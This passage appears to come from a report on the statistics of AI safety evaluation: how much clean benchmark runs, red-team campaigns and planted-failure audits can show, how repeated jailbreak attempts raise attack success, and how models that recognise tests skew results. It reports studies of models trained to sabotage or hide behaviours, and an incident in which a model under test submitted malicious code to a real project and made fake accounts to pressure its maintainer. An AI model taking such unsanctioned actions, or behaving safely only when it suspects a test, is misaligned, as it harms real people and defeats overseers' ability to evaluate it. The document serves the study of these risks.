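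Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, where both rates are for the tests actually run. The likelihood ratio for n independent tests without a failure is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Let Λ be the probability of finding no failures if risk is elevated, divided by the probability of finding none if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% (elevated) and 0.05% (not elevated), Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to 44%.

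The evidential ceiling is the most that any single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed benchmark, it is the shift produced by a clean result on the largest feasible number of tests. These are the numbers of clean tests that Kaur calculates when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
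|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With at most 100,000 tests, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Requiring a tenfold reduction in the odds would raise the threshold to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, and comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of half its value would lower it to about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

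Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts reduces the odds of the elevated hypothesis by a factor of about 14, while a run with one failure reduces them by a factor of about 7. But both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. A single failure in 520 prompts favours the elevated hypothesis only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

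The same formula applies to adaptive red teaming, with a whole campaign as the trial. The rates p₁ and p₀ become q₁ and q₀, the chances that a campaign finds a failure if risk is elevated and if it is acceptable. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one clean campaign reduces the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine, so a 50% probability falls to 10%. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if the failure rate per prompt were 0.1% under elevated risk and 0.05% under acceptable risk.

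These campaign rates are illustrative, and Kaur does not present them as measurements of any real procedure. The comparison is also between one prompt and a campaign that may contain hundreds. If q₀ were 85% instead of 10%, a clean campaign would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five clean campaigns would be weaker evidence than one at the original rates. A high attack success rate therefore does not make a clean result informative if the attack succeeds almost as often against acceptable models.

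Both rates can be measured in principle. To measure q₁, the team runs its campaign on models known to have the failure. To measure q₀, it needs models known to be acceptable, which Kaur considers harder to arrange. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, though. By the same arithmetic as Wilks' formula, it would take 29 successful campaigns out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 90%. It would take another 29 campaigns on acceptable models, all finding nothing, to show with the same confidence that q₀ is at most 10%.

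Even when both rates have been measured, finding no failures only changes the odds between two hypotheses. Kaur points out that finding none on one distribution of prompts does not bound the failure rate on another without a further assumption connecting the two.

### Calibrating a red team with planted failures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no sabotage (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The tests used simulated scenarios in which the model works as a research assistant at an AI company. AISI acknowledged that its method might miss models that act only when confident of success. How much this result should reassure anyone depends on how often the same tests would catch a model that would sabotage research.

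A team can estimate how likely its auditors are to catch failures by planting some in models and checking whether the auditors find them. This can give a bound without importance weights. Suppose a campaign has at least a probability d of catching any model whose failure rate in use is above some limit. If M independent campaigns find nothing and (1 − d)^M is at most 5%, the failure rate is below the limit with 95% confidence. With d at 90%, two campaigns that find nothing are enough. As with W, the value of d has to hold for every kind of failure that could exceed the limit.

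In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of other conversations.

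The audit caught all three saboteurs, but with 95% confidence this shows only that its detection rate, q₁, is above 37%. It raised no false alarms on the two safe models, which shows at the same confidence only that its false-alarm rate, q₀, is below 78%. An audit within these limits could still flag safe models more often than saboteurs, so five models are too few to guarantee that a clean result is evidence of safety. In an earlier blind exercise, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Three found it, which shows at the same confidence only that the detection rate is above about 25%.

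Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured detection on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and further training made it less likely to confess. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. The last column shows how many clean investigations would give 95% confidence if every failure had the stated detection rate:

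| Models and tools | Detection rate | Clean investigations needed |
|---|---|---|
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 4 |
| All models, ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 7 |
| Hardest training method, average across tools | 22.2% | 12 |
| Opposition to AI regulation, one training method, chat only | 1 in 16 | 47 |

The first three rates are averages over behaviours, which makes repeated investigations look more informative than they are. If an investigator always found the same half of all failures and never the other half, its average detection rate would be 50%. Treating five investigations as if they were independent would give a 3% chance that all five miss a randomly chosen failure, but the true chance would still be 50%.

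Detection also depended heavily on the tools. For the behaviour in the last row, a tool that tried many openings for the model's answers raised detection from 1 of 16 investigations to 15 of 16. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so these experiments do not measure q₀.

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, while natural failures may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. Auditors could detect a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them much less often than the planted examples suggest. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*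 lists two main challenges for auditing work, one of which is checking whether an audit has missed anything.

To support a failure-rate limit of one in a million, a team would have to plant failures that occur about that often in use and measure how often its red teaming finds them. It could, for example, train models to fail only when a prompt combines several uncommon features. But a red team might quickly find a failure triggered by a rare weapons question and miss one triggered by an unusual date format in a spreadsheet, even if both occurred equally often. The measured detection rate would therefore depend on which triggers the team planted, and the team would have to justify using them to represent failures it had never seen.

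## What does a tail bound mean when attackers choose the inputs?

A failure probability depends on the usage distribution, and attackers do not draw their prompts from the one that testers sampled. Suppose that only one prompt makes a model give a harmful answer, that it does so every time, and that it makes up one in a billion ordinary prompts. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁹, and a service that receives 100 million prompts a day produces one failure every ten days on average. Someone who knows the prompt can cause a failure every time. If that person posts it online and people send it 1,000 times a day, the failure probability across all prompts rises 10,000-fold to about 10⁻⁵, although the model has not changed.

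A bound for ordinary use applies to attackers only after it is multiplied by the largest importance weight of any failing prompt, as with a red team's search. A prompt's weight is its probability among attackers divided by its probability in ordinary use. The known prompt has a one-in-a-billion probability in ordinary use, so for an attacker who always sends it, the weight is a billion. The bound then becomes 1, which every failure probability satisfies. More testing on ordinary prompts would not help, because the rarer the prompt is in ordinary use, the larger its weight.

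### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

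A tester needs many more attempts than the attacker. By Wilks' formula, if all N answers to a prompt are harmless, the tester can be 95% confident that p, the probability of a harmful answer, is below about 3/N. But if p were 3/N, an attacker with N attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 harmless answers for each of the attacker's attempts, or 300,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

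In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small older model, without any jailbreak. A language model judge found no successes with one answer per request, but counted half of the requests as successes with 100 answers per request. Some answers were incoherent or off topic, so false positives may account for part of the increase.

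The formula does not hold when attempts are not independent. Repeating a prompt does not help an attacker if the model always picks the most likely token. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a higher chance of success than the formula predicts.

Differences between requests have the opposite effect. Suppose a model never complies with half of all harmful requests and complies with the other half 2% of the time, for an average of 1%. An attacker who makes 400 attempts, each with a new random request, has a 98% chance of at least one success, but only a 50% chance if all 400 attempts use the same random request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) represents such differences with a beta distribution. This implies that the chance that every attempt at a request fails shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts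 k, much more slowly than (1 − p)^k.

The provider may also close an attacker's account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. With ten accounts, the chance is about 61%.

### What a safety claim could cover

The simplest claim to test is a bound on the failure rate among ordinary users. A random sample of real prompts can support it, as long as future users resemble those sampled. Even a correct bound may leave out most of the harm. If attackers send 0.1% of all prompts and succeed with 5% of those, they add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure rate, about 50 times what ordinary users add if their failure rate is one in a million.

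A developer could instead make a claim about a specified population of attackers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose defining that population with a probabilistic threat model. The model specifies what counts as a successful attack, how likely attackers are to have each goal, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. Testers can then draw goals at random from the model and attack under those conditions. If 59 independent attacks all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such attacks would succeed.

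The developer still has to justify the assumed population, since nobody can sample future attackers. The list of goals can also be too narrow. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers chose in advance. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts to a current open-weight model produced harms that English benchmarks missed.

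A worst-case claim covers every possible input, regardless of how likely each one is. One successful attack disproves it, but it remains unproven however many attacks fail. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance, because the inputs and outputs of capable AI systems are effectively unlimited. A proof would need a calculation that covers all inputs, like the limit on how steeply a score can change in the earlier two-region example.

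In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that current verification methods rely on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice. Attackers keep finding new ways past the safeguards of leading models, and one crowdsourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. When a model samples its answers, almost any prompt has some chance, however small, of producing a harmful one. A useful claim about the worst case would therefore limit the highest such chance for any prompt.

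The developer could also claim that attacks take at least a certain amount of effort, measured in attempts, hours or money. It could test this by commissioning independent campaigns by people with stated skills and access, and recording how long each takes to succeed. By the same argument as for reactor temperatures, the shortest time among 59 campaigns gives a 95/95 bound, meaning that with 95% confidence, at least 95% of comparable campaigns would take longer. If none of the 59 succeeds within 100 hours, the bound is 100 hours, but establishing it takes 5,900 hours of work. The bound applies only to attackers who start from scratch, because once someone publishes a working prompt, the next attacker needs only minutes.

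The choice of unit matters too. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another small model, Vicuna-7B. One rewrote each request repeatedly and could collect up to 25 answers, while the other used a fixed story template and collected one. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the template attack's, but 50 points lower when each attack could use at most five answers. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Counting answers also leaves out the computation that some attacks use to run extra models or long optimisations for each answer.

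A red team that finds nothing has shown only that its effort was not enough to find a failure. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks "does not imply that those risks are low", since flaws often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources. The results can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Any bound on effort would have to specify these conditions.

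### When attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two such rates makes sense if they estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

Many comparisons of attacks are incoherent because they allow each attack a different number of attempts. In one published study of Llama 2 13B, one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack collected 392 answers to each request and used the one scored as most harmful, while the second collected only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time. Reducing that 98% to below 1% would require a chance per answer below about 1 in 39,000.

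Two models can have the same success rate on a single attempt but very different rates after repeated attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while a second complies with each request 20% of the time. After 49 attempts per request, the success rate is still 20% for the first model but almost 100% for the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their tests of Llama 2. Making its answers more random hardly changed the success rate for single answers, except at the most extreme settings, but it raised the rate at which at least one of 49 answers succeeded. They also sent each of a set of unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

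A measured success rate can be wrong because of the requests or the judge. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In an example of judge error, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other.

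Red teaming does not always need to produce a failure rate, because a confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists even if nobody can tell how often the failure would occur.

### Reasons to estimate tiny probabilities anyway

Even a very small failure probability under a broad distribution of artificial prompts can be evidence of a weakness that attackers could exploit. Suppose a model fails only when the prompt is six particular words in order, and the tester draws each word at random from a list of 100. The failure probability is 10⁻¹², but an attacker who learns the words can make the model fail every time.

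The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes several situations in which such estimates could help. The model may handle far more inputs in use than in training, so even very rare failures eventually occur. Attackers or other causes may also change the inputs so that a rare failure becomes common. The post also covers deceptive alignment, for which Wu and Hilton suggested a distribution broad enough to include every possible real prompt.

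Under such a distribution, an estimate clearly above zero is a reason to look for the cause, but a low estimate gives much less reassurance. Each failing prompt adds at least its own probability to the total, so an estimate can rule out every failure only if it is below the probability of the least likely prompt. For prompts of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Researchers have checked estimates for language models only down to about 10⁻⁹. ARC's experiments also covered only single-token outputs, whereas the behaviour it worries about probably involves long answers or a series of actions.

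Attackers may need little effort to find a failure even when its probability p is low. Someone drawing inputs at random from the broad distribution would need about 1/p attempts on average, but a guided search, such as the jailbreak algorithm that Wu and Hilton adapted, could be much faster.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves safely in all of those. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so N clean tests support a 95% upper bound of about

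3/((1 − r)N)

instead of 3/N. If the model recognises 90% of tests, the bound is ten times higher. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Even this correction assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

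According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this rate would be about 10% to 36%. But this rate applies only to the test conditions, where the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

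To see how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, running each scenario two to five times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
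| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%. However, the newer Anthropic models flagged a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment. If Opus 5.5 had identified 90% of its runs as tests, for example, the other 30 would support an upper bound of about 10%.

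Measuring how often a model recognises tests is also hard. After the task, the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for. It identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had in its reasoning during the task.

GPT-5.5 made no delivery attempts in 500 runs, but its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the exercise. Its failure rate could therefore be higher where an attack is easier.

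A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use, which would make the measured rate too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% is hard to interpret. But models can be wrong about whether a target is simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated persona.

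In replays of that incident, the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, though when asked directly it usually acknowledged that this would harm a real person. Direct questions alone would therefore have made the model look much safer than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model states that the situation is simulated.
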